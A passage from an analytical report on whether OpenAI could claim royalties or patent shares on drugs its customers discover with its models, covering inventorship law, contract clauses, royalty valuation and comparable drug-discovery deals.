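OpenAI has no claim on a customer's discovery unless a contract gives it a share. Its model cannot be an inventor. Its engineers built the tool but never had the particular molecule in mind, so they are no more its inventors than a microscope's makers would be. OpenAI has also given up any rights it might have had in the output.

A contract could give it a claim in several ways:

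| Type of clause | Who owns the patent | What OpenAI gets |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment | OpenAI, alone or together with the customer | Power to use the invention, license it to others and, at least as sole owner, sue copiers |
| Licence back | The customer | Permission to use the invention, and perhaps to license it to others |
| Income only | The customer | Payment when an agreed event occurs, such as a sale |

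Assigning a discovery to OpenAI would contradict, at least in spirit, the promise that customers own their output, and drug companies would have good reason to refuse. Even joint ownership is risky for them. Under US patent law, each co-owner may sell the invention without the other's consent and without sharing the proceeds, unless they agree otherwise, so OpenAI could license the drug to a competitor.

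Under a licence back, which is what Friar's Davos remark literally described, the customer would keep the patent. But OpenAI would profit mainly by sublicensing the patent to others, which would again threaten the customer's control of the market. A narrower licence would do less harm but earn OpenAI little.

An income-only clause fits Friar's podcast example best and would require no change to the ownership terms. A drug company could own its output and its patents and still owe OpenAI a percentage of its sales. The ownership clause is therefore good protection against OpenAI taking a discovery, but not against a payment the customer has agreed to make. Besides the rate and the trigger, which Friar left open, the contract would have to define which products count, how long payment lasts and what happens if the customer sells the patent.

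### A chemist's molecule

Suppose a chemist at a drug company asks an OpenAI model for molecules that might block an enzyme involved in a disease. The model returns twenty. She picks one and replaces part of it with a different group of atoms, because she expects the original to damage the liver. She makes and tests the new molecule, and it works.

OpenAI treats the company as the owner of the list of twenty, but the company cannot stop another user from receiving and using the same list.

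The chemist has a strong claim to be the inventor of the altered molecule. She had its exact structure in mind, she could describe it, and a competent laboratory could make it. If she has the usual employment contract, the patent goes to her company. As with any patent, the molecule must still be new and not obvious to experts.

Her claim would be weaker if she had tested the model's molecule without changing it. She would have chosen it and shown that it worked, but its complete structure would have come from the model. One could argue that she formed a definite idea of the molecule when she recognised its promise on the list. The office's comparison with laboratory equipment supports this, since nobody denies a chemist a patent because an instrument produced useful data. But AIPPI's *USPTO Issues New Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* interprets the guidance as requiring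 a human to form the idea of each claimed feature, and here the model would have supplied the main one. A careful company would have its chemists make and record their own changes.

The standard terms entitle OpenAI to its usual fees but no share of the income from a discovery. If the company had signed an income-only contract for 1% of sales, and annual sales of the drug were $500 million, it would owe OpenAI $5 million a year. It would owe this whether or not the chemist had altered the molecule, unless the contract made the payment depend on the model's contribution.

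### When an agent does nearly everything

Now suppose the chemist only tells an agent to find a drug for the disease. The agent reads the literature, chooses the enzyme, designs the molecules, orders tests from an outside laboratory and selects the best molecule. She reads its final report and approves it.

The company still owns the agent's report. Under OpenAI's service terms, the company is also responsible for what the agent does on its behalf, which would include the laboratory orders. Its rights to the test data would depend on its contract with the laboratory.

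The patent is in much more doubt. The chemist had a goal, which the patent office does not count as conception, and no other person designed the molecule. As AIPPI interprets the guidance, nobody would qualify as the inventor. If the company named the agent, the examiner should reject the application. If it named the chemist, the application might well succeed, because the office presumes the named inventor is correct. But a competitor could later ask a court to cancel the patent, and the agent's records would be useful evidence. The company might still patent something its staff worked out afterwards, such as a particular dose or tablet, but competitors could often get around that kind of patent.

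OpenAI could still receive a royalty after a drug lost its patent, depending on the contract. It would get nothing if the contract covered only patented products. If the contract covered all sales of the drug, OpenAI would still be paid, but on lower sales, because competitors could copy the drug much sooner. US law generally protects a new chemical drug from generic copies for five years after approval, even without a patent, but a good patent can protect it for much longer.

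OpenAI's argument for a share would therefore get stronger as its agent did more of the work, but the patent that made the share valuable would get weaker. In a dispute over payment, OpenAI might want to prove that the agent had designed the molecule, but a competitor could then use that proof against the patent. To protect the patent, the drug company would want records that emphasised its chemists' ideas, and it could use the same records to argue for a lower payment. A contract that paid OpenAI for every drug from a named project, regardless of who had thought of what, would avoid much of this conflict.

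### How OpenAI would find out

To collect a royalty on a drug, OpenAI would have to know that the drug existed. The most obvious place to look is its own records of customers' prompts and its models' answers. But under the May 2025 business agreement, this material is the customer's confidential information, and none of OpenAI's four permitted uses obviously includes searching it for discoveries to bill. However, OpenAI may use the material to enforce its policies, which include its product-specific terms. If OpenAI put a royalty in those terms, it could argue that searching for unpaid royalties was enforcement. A customer that signed a royalty contract would want the contract to rule out such searches.

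OpenAI might also have deleted the records by the time they were needed. It must delete a business customer's material within 30 days after the agreement ends, unless the law requires it to keep the material or the customer has agreed otherwise in writing. ConductAtlas reported the same deadline for the current version. A drug often needs a decade of development before it earns anything, so a customer could leave OpenAI years before the drug's first sale. Even complete records would show what the model suggested but not whether the suggestion worked in the laboratory.

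Public documents would help OpenAI a little. Patent applications normally become public 18 months after filing, and OpenAI could watch for new medicines from companies it knew were customers. But the inventors listed on an application are people, and applicants need not disclose which model they used. To link a patent to a particular conversation, OpenAI would have to search the confidential material again.

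OpenAI would therefore depend mainly on the customer to report its own discoveries. A royalty contract could require the customer to register each project in which it used the model and to tell OpenAI when it chose a drug candidate, filed a patent application, began a clinical trial or made its first sale. It could also let an independent accountant, bound to secrecy, inspect the customer's books. The accountant could check sales fairly easily, but not whether the model had contributed to the drug, because that is a scientific question and often a matter of opinion.

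The standard agreements contain nothing of this kind. The only audit reports in OpenAI's May 2025 agreement go to the customer and concern OpenAI's own security. Anthropic can require customers to answer reasonable questions about how they use its models, but only to check that they are following its usage policy. A model maker could negotiate reporting and inspection with a few large drug companies. Doing the same with millions of subscribers would be far too expensive, since most of them will never discover anything they can sell.

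## What a royalty on a discovery is and what it would be worth

Friar's example of a royalty on a medicine follows a long-standing practice in the drug industry. A small company often finds a promising molecule but cannot afford to test it in people. It licenses the molecule to a large company, which runs the clinical trials, seeks approval and sells the drug. The large company usually pays in instalments:

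- An upfront fee when the two companies sign. The small company keeps it even if the drug fails.
- Milestone payments, which are fixed sums due when the project reaches a stated stage, such as the start of a trial, approval, or $1 billion of yearly sales.
- A royalty on net sales, meaning sales after discounts and returns.

Neither company knows at signing whether the molecule will work, so they would struggle to agree on a single price. Instalments let the buyer pay a modest sum up front and much more if the drug succeeds.

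Royalties are often tiered, so the rate rises with sales. Suppose the rate is 5% on the first $500 million of yearly sales, 8% on the next $500 million and 10% above that. A drug with yearly sales of $1.2 billion would earn the small company $85 million, or about 7% of sales, though the company could truthfully announce a royalty of "up to 10%".

### What specialist AI companies have earned

Companies that use AI to discover drugs have signed many licences of this type. In January 2024, Alphabet's Isomorphic Labs (2024) announced that Eli Lilly would pay it $45 million upfront and up to $1.7 billion in milestone payments, plus royalties that could reach the low double digits. Novartis agreed to pay Isomorphic $37.5 million upfront and up to $1.2 billion in milestone payments for work on three targets, the molecules in the body that a drug acts on (Fortune, 2024). In March 2026, Lilly signed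 a deal with Insilico Medicine that included $115 million upfront, according to Bloomberg's *Lilly, Insilico Ink Deal on AI Drugs Worth Up to $2.75 Billion* (2026).

Headlines about drug discovery deals usually quote the largest possible total payment. The upfront money was about 4% of that total in Insilico's deal and about 3% in each of Isomorphic's, and the rest depends on drugs that may never work.

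Recursion and Schrödinger are public companies, so outsiders can follow what happens after the announcement. Recursion grows human cells in automated laboratories and uses AI to look for new drug targets and molecules. Schrödinger, founded in 1990, makes software that predicts how molecules will behave. The table combines figures from Recursion (2026) and Schrödinger's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report to US regulators. It also includes a $10 million payment from Sanofi in October 2026, reported in Insider Monkey's *Recursion (RXRX) Enters New Growth Phase as Sanofi Kicks Off Drug Collab*.

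| Deal | Upfront fee | Maximum milestones | Royalty | Received so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recursion with Roche and Genentech | $150 million | Over $300 million for each of up to 40 drug programmes | Up to high single digits | $216 million by August 2026 |
| Recursion with Sanofi | $100 million | $343 million for each of up to 15 programmes | Double digits | About $144 million by October 2026 |
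| Schrödinger with Novartis | $150 million | $2.272 billion | Mid-single to low double digits | $150 million, with no milestone revenue by the end of 2025 |

If all 40 programmes with Roche and its subsidiary Genentech succeeded completely, Recursion would earn more than $12 billion in milestones. More than four years after signing, it had received $66 million beyond the upfront fee. Some of this was for research data rather than drugs, including $30 million for a map of how genes affect a type of brain cell (Recursion, 2025). Genentech moved the partnership's first neuroscience target into an early discovery programme only in August 2026, so any royalty from it is probably more than a decade away.

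The Sanofi deal, which Recursion took over when it bought the British company Exscientia, has progressed further, but its early milestone payments are small. The fifth, which Recursion (2026) reported in February, was $4 million. In the first half of 2026, Recursion took in $4 million from all its partners and spent $191 million in cash on its operations.

Schrödinger is a better comparison for OpenAI because it both sells software and takes royalties. All 20 of the largest drug companies licensed its software in 2025. Novartis signed two contracts with it in November 2024. One gave Novartis more access to the software for three years, and the other, which includes the royalty, set up a joint search for new drugs.

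Schrödinger's software brought in $199.5 million in 2025 and its drug discovery business brought in $56.4 million, according to its annual results (Schrödinger, 2026). The company could earn royalties on 16 drug programmes and nearly $5 billion in future milestone payments, but its annual report still said only that it had "the potential" to earn royalties. In the first half of 2026, direct costs were 70% of drug discovery revenue but only 30% of software revenue, based on its August results (Schrödinger, 2026).

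Schrödinger has already made money from owning shares in its partners. It received $47.6 million for its stake in Morphic, a company it had co-founded, when Lilly bought Morphic in 2024. It also received a $10 million milestone payment and made a gain on its shares when Lilly bought Ajax, another company it had co-founded, in 2026. Lilly was paying for the drugs' prospects, so Schrödinger made this money years before any of them reached patients. In September 2026 it gave two early drug programmes to a new company, Tectora, in return for shares and possible milestones and royalties (Schrödinger, 2026).

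Large drug companies regularly accept royalties, so the anonymous Hacker News commenter who said that revenue-sharing demands kill talks with drug companies was wrong if the comment meant all such demands. But when these companies want only Schrödinger's software, they pay a fee. Bristol Myers Squibb did so again in 2026, when it signed a software agreement for Schrödinger's new AI agent. The Chinese drugmaker Simcere agreed to milestone payments and royalties that year, but Schrödinger is leading the design of that drug.

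### What drug companies get for a royalty

Specialist companies that earn royalties do much more than answer questions. Schrödinger assigns biochemists, medicinal chemists and other scientists to its joint projects. Recursion grew more than a trillion nerve cells, switched off genes in some of them and recorded the effects. It then tested the resulting predictions with Genentech in several rounds of experiments. Insilico gave Lilly exclusive worldwide rights to develop and sell the drugs.

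A customer on OpenAI's standard terms gets none of this. The model can suggest a molecule, but the customer has to make and test it, and a competitor can buy access to the same model at the same price. A drug company would be reluctant to give up part of its sales for something its rivals can buy for a few dollars.

OpenAI's charitable arm, the OpenAI Foundation, still considers data from experiments valuable. In the foundation's *Public Data for Health*, Mahajan and Trefethen (2026) wrote that they expected many of the remaining breakthroughs against disease to come from combining new models with more data. The foundation was giving researchers more than $125 million to create and preserve such data. Recursion already combines the two, using an AI agent with what it calls "frontier AI reasoning" to search its private maps for drug targets. In that arrangement, the specialist with the data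 can earn the royalty, and the maker of a general model is one of its suppliers.

OpenAI could become more like the specialists by contributing scientists, laboratory work or exclusive models to a project. It would then have a much better case for a royalty, but it would also take on costs it doesn't have when it sells tokens.

### Royalties on research tools

The closest precedent for a royalty on discoveries made with a general model is the reach-through royalty. The supplier of a research tool charges it on products that customers discover with the tool, even though the products do not contain the tool. A microscope maker would charge one if it took 1% of the sales of every drug a laboratory found with its microscopes.

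Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer invented a way to insert genes from one organism into another. From 1981, Stanford University let any company license the technique for $10,000 on signing, at least $10,000 a year and a royalty, which for finished medicines fell from 1% to 0.5% as sales grew. Feldman, Colaianni and Liu (2007), in *Lessons from the Commercialization of the Cohen-Boyer Patents*, counted 468 licensees and $255 million of income.

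OpenAI could cite this as proof that hundreds of companies will pay a small royalty on a widely useful technique. But Stanford had a stronger claim than a supplier of AI would. Companies used the technique to manufacture their products, for example by putting the human insulin gene into bacteria that then produced insulin, so making those products without a licence would have infringed Stanford's patents. A drug company, by contrast, does not need a language model to manufacture a molecule that the model helped it find.

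The chemical company DuPont had a claim more like OpenAI's. It controlled patents on OncoMouse, a mouse engineered to develop cancer, and on Cre-lox, a method of altering specific genes in specific tissues. Scientists used both to study disease, and neither became part of a drug. DuPont sought rights in commercial products that came from this research and restricted how scientists could share their mice. Many academics objected. Between 1998 and 2000, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, negotiated agreements that freed non-commercial researchers from the most burdensome terms.

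In December 1999, the NIH also issued guidance encouraging the universities it funds to supply research tools to companies for internal use without seeking royalties on the final product. It warned them against accepting tools on terms that would give the supplier exclusive rights to their new inventions. The guidance does not bind commercial suppliers such as OpenAI, but a university that follows it would have to refuse some of the broader claims a supplier might make.

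Courts have given little help to owners of research tools who have no contract. Housey Pharmaceuticals had patents on a method of screening chemicals for their effect on a chosen protein. It accused the German company Bayer of using the method abroad and bringing the results into the US, where the law forbids importing a product "made by" a patented process. In *Bayer v. Housey* (2003), the Federal Circuit ruled for Bayer, holding that this law covers manufactured goods, not information, and that identifying a drug by screening does not count as making it.

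Housey could still ask for a royalty in a contract. Bayer argued that Housey misused its patents by seeking royalties on drugs the patents did not cover, but a trial court rejected that argument in 2002, partly because Housey had offered customers other ways to pay. OpenAI also has no claim on a drug without a contract, and its legal position would likewise be safer if it offered customers an ordinary fee as an alternative to a royalty.

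### Do stacked claims deter research?

The best-known objection to reach-through royalties comes from *Can Patents Deter Innovation?* (1998), by the law professors Heller and Eisenberg. Economists had long worried that people overuse a resource that nobody owns, such as a common pasture. Heller and Eisenberg described the reverse problem, an "anticommons", in which so many people can block the use of a resource that it is underused. They feared this would happen in medical research because a scientist might need permission from the owners of many genes, techniques and materials.

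They discussed reach-through agreements as one cause. Such an agreement might give the tool's owner a royalty, a licence to future discoveries or an option to obtain one. These terms cover both versions of Friar's drug example. They accepted that these agreements can help a researcher who has little money, because payment comes only after a success. But when several suppliers use them, each adds its own claim without considering the others, and together the claims can make a drug unprofitable, which lawyers call royalty stacking. Owners may also have conflicting rights, such as two exclusive options on the same discovery.

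Other researchers then looked for projects that had been stopped this way and found few. For *Effects of Research Tool Patents and Licensing on Biomedical Innovation*, Walsh, Arora and Cohen (2003) interviewed about 70 people at drug and biotechnology companies, universities and elsewhere, who rarely knew of a worthwhile project that had stopped because of patents on tools. Companies bought licences, found other methods, worked in countries without the patent or quietly ignored it. In a later survey by Walsh, Cho and Cohen (2005), *View from the Bench*, about 1% of academic scientists reported that a patent had delayed a project by more than a month, and none had abandoned one. They had more trouble getting physical materials from other laboratories, which did not fulfil roughly one request in five.

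These findings weaken the prediction of a general breakdown, but they are limited reassurance for OpenAI. Scientists often coped by ignoring patents, and a contract they have signed is harder to ignore. An interview study can also miss projects that nobody started because the terms looked unattractive.

Studies that compared similar research with and without restrictions found larger effects. *Of Mice and Academics* (Murray and colleagues, 2016) found that after the NIH's agreements with DuPont, scientists cited papers on the affected mice more often than before, relative to papers on other engineered mice. Much of the increase came from newcomers and new lines of research. However, DuPont had imposed several restrictions, so the study cannot show how much DuPont's claim on future products mattered by itself.

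*Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (Williams 2013) studied human genes that Celera decoded before the public genome project did. For up to two years, Celera sold access to this data and required companies to negotiate a licence before using it in products. These genes attracted 20% to 30% less later research and product development than comparable genes that were public from the start. But *How Do Patents Affect Follow-on Innovation?* (Sampat and Williams 2019) found that gene patents had no significant effect on average. A royalty on AI-aided discoveries would resemble Celera's contracts more than those patents, which is a reason to take the larger effect seriously. The main difference is that Celera was briefly the only source of some of its data, while OpenAI has several rivals.

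### The value of a royalty in numbers

A supplier can estimate what a future royalty is worth by multiplying three quantities:

Expected present value = probability of approval × royalty rate × discounted sales

Discounting converts future income into its value today. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a dollar due in 11 years is worth 35 cents now, and a dollar due in 20 years is worth 15 cents.

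Suppose OpenAI has a 2% royalty on a drug that is about to enter clinical trials. The drug has a 10% chance of approval. If approved, it will sell $1 billion a year for ten years, starting in year 11.

1. The ten years of sales add up to $10 billion, but with a 10% discount rate they are worth about $2.37 billion today.
2. A 2% royalty on those sales is worth $47.4 million.
3. Because the drug has only a 10% chance of approval, the royalty is worth about $4.7 million.

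OpenAI would need about 210 such candidates to have royalties worth $1 billion today. About 21 of them would become drugs, compared with roughly 50 new drugs the US regulator approves in a typical year. $1 billion is about one week of OpenAI's revenue, which was running at roughly $50 billion a year in late 2026.

Published estimates suggest that the illustration is somewhat generous. Mahajan and Trefethen gave a 90% failure rate for clinical trials, which matches the illustration's 10% chance of approval. *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011–2020* (Biotechnology Innovation Organization and partners, 2021) reported a lower success rate of 7.9%, and an average of 10.5 years from the first trial to approval. *Estimation of Clinical Trial Success Rates and Related Parameters* (Wong, Siah and Lo, 2019) reported a higher success rate of 13.8%.

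Sales of $1 billion a year are well above average. Deloitte's *Be Brave, Be Bold* (2025) forecast average peak sales of about $510 million for the late-stage drugs of 20 large companies, and most drugs take several years to reach their peak. DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen (2016) used a discount rate of 10.5% in *Innovation in the Pharmaceutical Industry*, a widely cited estimate of research costs.

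The right royalty rate is the hardest to judge. Specialists' rates reach 10% or more for the best-selling drugs, while Stanford's went as low as 0.5%. Schrödinger was entitled to "low single-digit" royalties on Morphic's clinical programmes, according to Schrödinger (2024). A 2% royalty for a general model would therefore roughly match that of a specialist that had helped to build Morphic.

The table changes one input of the illustration at a time, except in the last row.

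| Input changed | Value per candidate | Candidates needed for $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None | $4.7 million | 210 |
| Chance of approval 7.9% | $3.7 million | 270 |
| Chance of approval 13.8% | $6.5 million | 150 |
| Royalty 0.5% | $1.2 million | 840 |
| Royalty 10% | $23.7 million | 42 |
| Yearly sales $510 million | $2.4 million | 410 |
| Discount rate 10.5% | $4.4 million | 230 |
| Approval 7.9%, sales $510 million, discount rate 10.5% | $1.8 million | 560 |

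Doubling the chance of approval, the royalty rate or the sales has the same effect, because the formula multiplies them. But their plausible ranges differ, with published approval rates varying by less than a factor of two and royalty rates by a factor of twenty. The royalty rate is also the only one of the three that OpenAI could negotiate, so the company's bargaining power affects the result more than the exact chance of approval does.

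Sales vary even more between individual drugs. Merck's cancer medicine Keytruda sold about $29.5 billion in 2024, and a 2% royalty on it would have earned $590 million that year. A few royalties could therefore be worth more than hundreds of others, but nobody can reliably pick them in advance. With only ten candidates, OpenAI would have a 35% chance of seeing none approved.

The $4.7 million estimate values the royalty from when a drug enters trials, but OpenAI's models would mostly help before that. If a third of discovery projects produce a candidate for trials, and this takes three years, a royalty agreed at the start of a project would be worth about $1.2 million. That is still far more than the $320 the chemist in the earlier example paid for tokens, which explains why a royalty appeals to OpenAI and why a customer might prefer to pay for tokens.

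Better AI could improve these figures. If it doubled the chance of approval to 20% and brought sales forward by three years, the royalty in the illustration would be worth $12.6 million per candidate, and OpenAI would need about 80 candidates for the royalties to be worth $1 billion. But each drug would still have to go through trials, which even a very good model cannot replace.

For comparison, Novartis paid Schrödinger $150 million at the start of their partnership. OpenAI would need 2% royalties on about 32 drug candidates entering trials to match that value, and it would wait more than a decade for the cash. An AI company with large bills to pay before 2030 should care more about the upfront fee than the royalty.

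### Does a royalty align interests?

Friar called a share of sales "great alignment" between OpenAI and its customer. She was right that a royalty shares risk. The 2% royalty in the illustration is worth the same on average as a fixed fee of $4.7 million due when the drug enters trials. But a company that pays the fee loses that money if the drug fails, as nine out of ten do. Under the royalty, it pays $20 million a year if the drug succeeds and nothing if it fails.

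A young company with one drug and little cash might welcome this. A large drug company has dozens of candidates, so its successes can pay for its failures without OpenAI's help. It may well prefer the fee, which it can budget for. Risk-sharing also works best when the supplier can afford to wait for its money. OpenAI was spending more cash than it took in, so it is not an obvious choice to finance other companies' drugs for a decade.

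A royalty also rewards quality, though only weakly. Suppose OpenAI could raise a drug's chance of approval from 10% to 11% by running its models for longer and checking the results more carefully. In the illustration, this would add about $24 million to the present value of expected sales but less than $0.5 million to OpenAI's royalty. If the extra work cost $1 million, OpenAI would lose money on it. Under usage-based pricing, the drug company could buy the extra computing itself. A royalty can discourage waste, as Friar's argument suggests, but a small one could also lead OpenAI to provide too little computing.

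The drug company would treat the royalty as a tax on sales, due even if the drug lost money. For a typical patented drug, the effect would be small. If a pill costs $5 to make and sells for $100, a 2% royalty raises the cost of each sale from $5 to $7, and the company would still want to sell it.

Royalties could make a drug for a rare disease unprofitable. Suppose the drug brings in $100 million a year and costs $85 million to make, monitor and market. Paying the AI supplier 2% of sales would reduce the company's profit from $15 million to $13 million. If the company also owed 10% to a specialist that designed the molecule and 4% to a university that discovered the target, it would lose $1 million a year. It would then have good reason to drop the drug, which would leave patients without it and end the royalties to all three suppliers.

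A fixed fee would not cause this problem. Once the company has paid the fee, it cannot recover the money by dropping the drug, so it should continue as long as sales exceed the remaining costs. But a high fee can stop a company from starting a project, especially if the company has little cash.

Drug companies have ways to limit stacking. A contract can reduce one supplier's royalty when the company also owes royalties to others, or set a minimum rate. Novartis's royalty to Schrödinger is subject to "certain specified reductions". OpenAI could agree to similar terms, but it would then earn less on the projects with the most contributors, and AI-aided drug discovery projects often have many contributors.

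A royalty would also affect which projects a customer brought to OpenAI. If a company had two equally good molecules, it would rather develop the one without a royalty. If it could choose between a royalty and a fee separately for each project, it would tend to choose the royalty for projects that were unlikely to succeed and the fee for its most promising ones. OpenAI would then hold royalties on projects with worse odds than the industry average, and the estimate of $4.7 million would be too high. OpenAI could avoid this by requiring a royalty on all of a customer's projects, but the customer would find that much harder to accept.

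Even in a successful partnership, the drug company makes the important decisions. According to Schrödinger, Bristol Myers Squibb was developing a cancer drug with it but returned the drug after changing priorities. A supplier that relies on royalties can lose its income this way however good its work was. Licences often require the buyer to make reasonable efforts to develop a drug, but a supplier would struggle to prove that a company with many projects should have chosen a different one.

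OpenAI's interests could also conflict with those of its other customers. If it had a royalty on one company's obesity drug, it would gain when that drug outsold a rival's, and the rival might be using ChatGPT for its own research. Schrödinger handles this with what it calls a firewall, rules and technical barriers that keep the confidential information of software customers and research partners separate. OpenAI would need something at least as strict, because a drug company that didn't trust the protections could take its most valuable research elsewhere.

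## Free computing power in return for a share, and the drug-research deals of 2026

On 3 February 2026, thirteen days after Friar's remark at Davos, Sam Altman described a version in which OpenAI would contribute resources first. He was speaking with Jeetu Patel, president of the networking company Cisco, at Cisco's AI Summit in San Francisco. Altman imagined OpenAI spending billions of dollars on inference, the running of trained models, to cure diseases, according to Briefly's *OpenAI CEO outlines AI revenue opportunities*. He said OpenAI might explore partnerships in which "we pay for that cost in partnership with the drug company" and then receive a royalty.

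Altman's idea would apply only to work that needs more resources than customers could supply alone, according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman Explores New Economics for AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*. Bloomberg Law described the candidates as firms that make significant use of OpenAI's technology to find drugs. Altman reportedly said that ordinary API customers would keep whatever they developed. This comes second-hand, from UNN's *OpenAI plans to invest in AI-driven drug development in exchange for royalties* (2026), but it agrees with Kevin Weil's post of late January.

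### Who pays when the research fails

Friar had left open whether a share of sales would replace the customer's ordinary fees. In Altman's version, the share would replace at least the fees for the AI, so OpenAI would lose that money if the project failed. If it succeeded, the drug company might pay far more than the AI would have cost.

The customer would give up a percentage of sales, as in Friar's podcast example, and would keep the patent. Friar's remarks at Davos, taken literally, described a licence to the drug, but Altman did not ask for one.

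His version largely answers the complaint about paying twice, because the customer would pay nothing for the AI until it had a drug to sell. It only partly answers the complaint that OpenAI would be charging for other people's work, because OpenAI would have risked its own money, but only on the AI. If a failed project cost $100 million and the AI accounted for $5 million of that, the drug company would still bear 95% of the loss.

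Altman's version would cost OpenAI more. A royalty on top of fees would bring in extra money, however late, but his version would replace income today with possible income more than a decade away, while OpenAI still had to pay for its data centres.

OpenAI would also need high royalties or modest computing bills. In the earlier illustration, a 2% royalty agreed at the start of a project was worth about $1.2 million. To recover $1 million of computing costs, OpenAI would need a royalty of about 1.7%. To recover $10 million, it would need about 17%, which is more than most specialists get. The finances would be even harder at Altman's scale. If a drug entering trials had a 10% chance of approval, and would then sell as much every year for ten years as Keytruda did in 2024, OpenAI would need a royalty of about 14% for its share to be worth $1 billion.

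Free AI might cost OpenAI less than the list price. Its direct costs were about two thirds of its revenue in 2025 (an adjusted gross margin of 33%), so $10 million worth of AI might cost it about $6.7 million to run. But this saving exists only if OpenAI has computing power to spare. Friar had said that more compute would have won customers faster. If so, OpenAI could have sold the computing power it gives a drug company to someone else at full price.

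### Royalties, shares and grants

Altman called OpenAI a possible "investor", but OpenAI would provide computing in return for a royalty, whereas a venture capital firm gives a young company cash in return for shares. The company can spend that cash on trials, salaries or a rival's AI, but it could use OpenAI's computing only to run OpenAI's models.

| Arrangement | What the supplier or investor puts in | What the company gives up | If the project fails |
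|---|---|---|---|
| Usage-based pricing | AI, for a fee | The fee | The supplier keeps the fee |
| Fee plus royalty | AI, for a fee | The fee and part of the sales | The supplier keeps the fee |
| Altman's proposal | Free AI | Part of the sales | The supplier loses what the AI cost |
| Venture capital | Cash | Shares | The investor still owns part of the company |
| Shares for services | Free AI | Shares | The supplier still owns part of the company |

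Shares give the supplier a claim on everything the company owns, including its other drugs. The supplier may also be able to sell them long before a medicine reaches patients, as Schrödinger did when Eli Lilly bought Morphic. A supplier can sell a royalty early too, but a buyer will pay little for one on a drug that has not yet entered trials. Shares also don't make a marginal drug unprofitable, as a royalty can, because shareholders profit only after the company has covered its costs.

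The drawback of taking shares is that they suit small companies better than large ones. In a start-up with one drug, the share price depends heavily on that drug. In a company as large as Novo Nordisk, the share price would depend very little on whether OpenAI's model had been useful, and a royalty on a named project would reflect the result much better.

OpenAI already owns shares in Chai Discovery, a company that sells AI for drug discovery and began in OpenAI's offices in 2024, according to *OpenAI孵化的AI制药独角兽，9个月征服6家跨国药企，捅破行业天花板* (华尔街见闻 [Wallstreetcn], 2026). The article doesn't give the size of the stake or indicate whether OpenAI received any of it in return for services, so this looks more like ordinary venture investing than a model for Altman's proposal. It does show how quickly shares can gain value. *Chai Discovery raises $400M as AI drug discovery booms* (Dina, 2026) reports that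 Chai raised $400 million in July 2026 at a valuation of $3.8 billion, triple its previous one. None of its molecules had entered human trials by then.

The OpenAI Foundation has dealt with the shortage of capital by giving grants instead. Mahajan and Trefethen argued that some valuable datasets may never exist because no single institution has enough incentive or capacity to pay for them. Altman gave a similar reason for investing, but the foundation's grants fund data that many researchers can use. One grant goes to OpenADMET, a project that tests how well AI can predict the way the body absorbs a drug. A royalty could not fund this work because nobody sells the result.

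### Is free AI worth a royalty to a drug company?

In *Why OpenAI’s drug royalties proposal won’t work*, Albergotti (2026) argued that OpenAI was offering help with the wrong part of drug development. AI can propose plenty of molecules that are unlikely to poison people. Drugs designed with AI have done better than others in phase 1 trials, which test safety, but have been no more likely to win approval. He concluded that trials hold medicine back more than discovery does. Trials keep getting more expensive, and he thought AI could reduce their cost only slightly. Biologists also lack the data to explain much of what cells and proteins do, so the models' predictions remain unreliable. He compared OpenAI's proposal to giving Stephen King free Microsoft Word in exchange for a share of his next book's royalties.

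The comparison with King, who can afford Word, works for small amounts of AI, which any drug company can afford. It works less well for the projects Altman had in mind, because those are assumed to need more computing than the customer can pay for.

Albergotti's argument about trials is stronger, but it relies on drugs designed with older AI systems. Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan was much more hopeful about new models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches its own drug discovery programs to tackle diseases*. He said they could shorten drug development from twelve years to seven or eight, and that better safety predictions could raise the success rate from 8% to 16%.

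If Narasimhan is right, a royalty would be cheap. For a drug that would sell $1 billion a year, doubling the success rate from 8% to 16% adds about $190 million to the present value of expected sales when trials begin. A 2% royalty on all expected sales would cost the company about $7.6 million in present value. But his figures are a forecast, and a drug company would want to see the improvement in its own trials before paying for it. It would also have no reason to pay OpenAI a royalty if another supplier offered the same improvement for a fee.

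### What OpenAI's drug-company partners pay

OpenAI worked with drug companies well before Friar's remarks. Eli Lilly began using OpenAI's models in 2024 to look for medicines against drug-resistant bacteria, according to Fierce Biotech's *OpenAI launches biotech-specific AI model dubbed GPT-Rosalind*. OpenAI also had agreements with Moderna, Sanofi and Formation Bio, which uses AI to develop drugs, according to The Daily Upside's *OpenAI Teams with Novo Nordisk to Speed Prescription Drug Development*.

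These older agreements almost certainly contain no royalty. Weil wrote in January that OpenAI was not making such deals, and Altman said in February that it had no partnerships in which it paid for the AI and took a royalty. Both statements would have been false or badly misleading if Lilly or Sanofi had already promised OpenAI a share.

The agreement with Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of the weight-loss drug Wegovy, came in April, after both statements. The Daily Upside asked the two companies whether the agreement followed the licensing model that Friar had described on the podcast, but neither replied.

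The details they made public suggest an ordinary supply contract. The partnership began with programmes in research, manufacturing and commercial operations, and Novo also wanted to improve its supply chain and distribution. A royalty on new drugs would be an unusual way to pay for supply-chain work. Darwin Research reported that Novo said it had arranged the deal with "strict data protection, governance, and human oversight", but those safeguards concern how OpenAI handles Novo's information, not what OpenAI earns.

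In September, Novo also signed an agreement with Anthropic. According to Jensen (2026), in *Novo looks to Anthropic’s AI models to ‘supercharge’ drug development*, Novo planned to test Claude Science, Anthropic's workbench for researchers, on selected research tasks and to use Anthropic's models for writing software. Novo didn't disclose the financial details of that deal either. If Novo owed OpenAI a royalty on every drug that OpenAI's models had helped find, it would have to work out which supplier had contributed to which drug. Novo could have accepted that burden for one named project, but a royalty across its research seems unlikely.

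| Partner or purchase | Date | OpenAI's part | Public information on payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eli Lilly | 2024 | Search for drugs against resistant bacteria | No known royalty |
| Moderna, Sanofi, Formation Bio | Before 2026 | Help with drug development | No known royalty |
| Novo Nordisk | April 2026 | AI for research, manufacturing and sales | Neither company would say whether OpenAI gets a share |
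| First users of GPT-Rosalind | April 2026 | Early access to a life-sciences model | No known royalty |
| Orchestra Bio | October 2026 | OpenAI bought the company | Price undisclosed |

None of these deals has a publicly known royalty, milestone payment or shared patent, and no other value-sharing deal by OpenAI had become widely known by the start of December 2026. This lack of public information is weaker evidence than a published contract would be, because companies seldom publish their agreements with software suppliers, and a small royalty on drugs that do not yet exist could stay private for years.

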